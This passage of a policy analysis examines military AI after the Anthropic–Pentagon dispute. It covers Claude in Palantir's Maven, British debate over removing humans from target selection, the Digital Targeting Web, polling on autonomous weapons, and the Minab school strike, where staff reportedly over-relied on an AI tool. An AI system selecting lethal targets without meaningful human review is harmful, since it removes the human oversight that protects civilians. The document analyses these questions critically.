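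Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*). A week later 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that no company could promise safe products "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such petitions rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling improve this one's chances.

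Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". A month earlier, Toh and Mullins had written that it was unclear whether the military had found an adequate replacement. Other parts of the government are still customers. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given vetted American public-sector security teams access to its cyber model, Claude Mythos 5.2, but that the teams' own staff must still confirm each flaw it finds and approve each repair.

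The dispute was entirely about the risk to American operations and the rights of an American company. Nobody involved appears to have argued that Anthropic's limits might reassure allies. If needing partners were a strong reason for Washington to keep constraints, this would have been an obvious time for someone in the Pentagon to say so.

### Allies whose systems contain Claude

The blacklisting affects allies first through their companies. Hegseth's original order barred any "contractor, supplier or partner" of the US military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Armstrong imagined a London consultancy that uses Claude to analyse documents for a client that sells software to an American defence contractor. The order might have forced the consultancy to choose between Claude and its client.

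Judge Lin's ruling removed the broadest version of the threat. The remaining threat applies to work a company does under a Pentagon contract. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises businesses "inside or outside the U.S." to find out where they use Anthropic's products, because contracts may require them to report that use and stop it if the department tells them to. A British supplier could probably keep using Claude for its payroll but might have to remove it from a targeting program it builds for the Americans. Cases between these two would be open to legal dispute.

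Shared software is a harder problem. The Maven Smart System used prompts and workflows built with Claude, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software*. One of them said Palantir would have to replace Claude with another model and rebuild parts of the program. The Pentagon still decided to make Maven a program of record, which makes it easier to adopt across the forces, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). NATO's version of Maven may be different, but a partner that had tested the American version with Claude inside would have to repeat its tests once the model was replaced, a decision Washington made alone.

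Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, points out that Anthropic objected to mass *domestic* surveillance, meaning surveillance of Americans. No one in the dispute offered to protect Germans or other Europeans. European regulators would notice that gap, because they still remember the 2013 disclosures about American spying on allied countries.

European defence ministries are looking for ways to rely less on American technology and on Palantir, according to Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026), in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*. The Pentagon feared that a supplier could disable a model during an operation, and similar "kill switch" fears about the United States circulate in the British parliament, according to Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*.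 In both cases the customer worries far more about losing the software than about human control over targets.

### Britain and the person in the loop

In the British debate, a person "in the loop" approves each attack, while a person "on the loop" supervises the system and can intervene but does not approve each one. The 2022 policy did not rule out either. In 2026 officials began to discuss dropping human choice of targets, which suggests they had treated it as the norm in practice.

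Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 1 June that British defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One of them said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor added that other NATO countries were debating similar changes. Al Carns, then armed forces minister, said around the same time that machines might in some circumstances decide for themselves to strike, and that forces needed to be able to take the person out of the loop when necessary. The Bulgarian news site Vesti relayed his remark from a Guardian report.

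Carns was describing an ability to keep in reserve, not a new standard for every strike. That ability is easiest to justify for an air-defence battery facing forty drones at once. But once a system can attack without approval, the rule about when it may do so is a setting, and a wartime commander under pressure will want to change it.

Sir David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has changed his mind about autonomous weapons, according to the same Guardian report. In 2014 he chaired a University of Birmingham commission that doubted whether such weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants or judge proportionality. He now thinks designers could build the military's existing ethical rules into a machine, which could then attack legitimate targets, including people, under some human oversight. His reasons were the faster pace of war and the arrival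 of generative AI. He also thinks people will inevitably move from being in the loop to being on the loop.

Omand's argument deserves more weight than the remark about adversaries because Omand claims that the technology has improved, not just that others will misuse it. The argument still needs test results to support it.

Andy Burnham's government has since replaced the one Carns spoke for, and the newest official statements are more cautious. UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document* reports that Luke Pollard, minister for defence readiness and industry, told parliament that humans must be involved in the use of weapons that detect, select and engage targets. He also said Britain had joined the UN consensus on preparing a new instrument. Britain had previously considered existing humanitarian law sufficient.

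This is the best British evidence that the rules are becoming stricter, and it is a real shift in diplomacy. But on weapons, Pollard again referred to "context-appropriate" human involvement. Britain could therefore loosen its practice, sign a new UN text and keep its 2022 policy without contradicting itself.

### The Digital Targeting Web

Britain's largest project in this area is the Digital Targeting Web, which will connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. POST, the British parliament's science and technology office, says it is meant to let forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster. The first elements were due in 2026. POST compares it with Ukraine's Delta, which the Ukrainian government said supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

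The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* sets out criteria for people who want to work on the targeting web, including "Assume automation; prove trust". Under this criterion, designers should plan for operations at machine speed, with automated processes, explanations of what the software does, and audit trails that nobody can alter. They should also use "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into the software so that it applies them automatically.

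The first half of that criterion is a bad sign for human control. If designers assume automation, they have to justify any step that waits for a person, whereas under a rule that humans always choose targets, they would have to justify leaving the person out. The second half could help a partner more than any current policy does. A permanent record of approvals is close to what the airfield host would ask for, and a rule written in code is easier to inspect than an officer's habits. The British system could end up with fewer human decisions and better evidence about each of them.

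It is unclear whether the ministry would show that evidence to allies. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025), members of its ethics advisory panel wanted it to explain the human's role more clearly, as a "legal and moral point", and to draw on recent research about human control. They also thought the government's defence review had missed a chance to recognise the ministry's responsibility for shaping norms and law on AI.

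Britain is already issuing contracts for related work. Computer Weekly lists Oracle, BT and Faculty AI among the suppliers under a framework that will be the main route for delivering Asgard, an army programme to find and strike targets faster. If Britain wants the software to log approvals or carry partners' restrictions, requiring these features in the contracts now would be much cheaper than adding them later.

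### What did the polls ask?

Voters could push the other way, but the evidence on what they want is old. The German and South Korean figures that Lin-Greenberg cited come from a December 2018 Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. About 18,800 adults in 26 countries answered online, and overall 61 per cent opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. The question explained that these weapons, unlike today's drones, select and attack targets without human intervention. When Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries in late 2020, overall opposition was 62 per cent, and opposition in Germany had fallen from 72 to 68 per cent.

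Both surveys came before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Their questions described a weapon with no person involved, and did not mention an officer who sets limits or watches, or say what the enemy had. In survey experiments with Americans, published in 2016, Michael Horowitz found that support rose when respondents heard that other countries or armed groups were developing such weapons, or that the weapons would protect American troops. British officials were making the first argument in 2026, so the old figures probably overstate how much resistance they would meet.

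Even a new round of the Ipsos poll would use the wrong question for the airfield host. A voter might reject autonomous weapons for her own army but not mind an ally flying them from a local base, or the reverse. A better experiment would describe the same mission to everyone, tell a random half that an officer approves each target and the other half that software does, and then ask whether the government should lend the runway. The difference between the two groups would roughly measure how much voters' support depends on human control, which bears on q in the simple model.

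### Enemies, jamming and allies

Officials cite adversaries as the main reason for loosening the rules. The Pentagon's memorandum was about outpacing China, and the British official argued that enemies would not hold back. This is an incomplete argument for removing a human check. An enemy's willingness to let machines choose targets shows that it accepts the risk of mistakes, but it doesn't show that letting machines choose wins battles or that a slower approval would lose them.

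Ukraine's experience gives a better reason. Semafor reports that AI-guided drones there can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. Nobody can approve a jammed drone's target, so its commander must either let it attack within limits set before launch or lose the drone and the attack. Britain will learn from this directly, because an agreement Burnham signed in August gives it access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and lets it train its military systems on battlefield data.

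Cost is harder to separate from the other motives. The American budget for 2027 sets aside $54 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, according to Vesti. Cole and Wilkinson put Britain's planned spending on autonomous systems at over $6.6 billion by 2030, and mention that AI can free people for more complex work. An army that buys far more drones than it has operators will eventually want each operator to supervise several. But the spending also covers remotely piloted machines, so it does not show that governments want fewer human decisions.

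On 22 September, Burnham announced an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States, and Cole and Wilkinson list increased military interoperability as one of its aims. In *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, RUSI expects the targeting web to strengthen interoperability with NATO. Both are reasons to connect systems, but neither is a reason to drop a human check.

Britain's wish to fight alongside the United States could still plausibly lead it to loosen its practice later. If an American network reassigned every target that a British officer took ten minutes to approve, British commanders would notice that they were getting fewer missions and could feel pressure to approve targets faster. This is a prediction for now, whereas the influence of Russia and China on the debate is already documented.

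The American changes are the strongest evidence of loosening in 2026, because they took the form of a contract clause and a blacklisting that an appeals court upheld. Britain's reconsideration is weaker evidence, since ministers have not announced a new rule. Britain's move at the UN and OpenAI's published limits are some evidence of stricter rules, but the UN instrument does not exist yet, and a company's limits depend on how its customer interprets them.

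### After the Minab school strike

A disaster might do more to tighten the rules than any ally's objection. During the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab. Cole and Wilkinson write that the strike allegedly relied on outdated data, that an algorithm reportedly identified the target, and that human oversight failed to catch the error. A UN fact-finding mission has found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike may have been a war crime.

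Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation into what went wrong. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at US Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven. They also said it was not uncommon for users of such tools to develop working practices that differ from the contract terms. If so, an ally could not learn much from Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits about how staff in a busy headquarters use the tools.

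Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for anything that should disqualify it and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This check is tighter, and it might have caught an old photograph of a building that had become a school. But it addresses a failure of human review with more software, and an officer who had stopped questioning the program's first recommendation could easily treat a clean result from the second check as a reason to stop looking.
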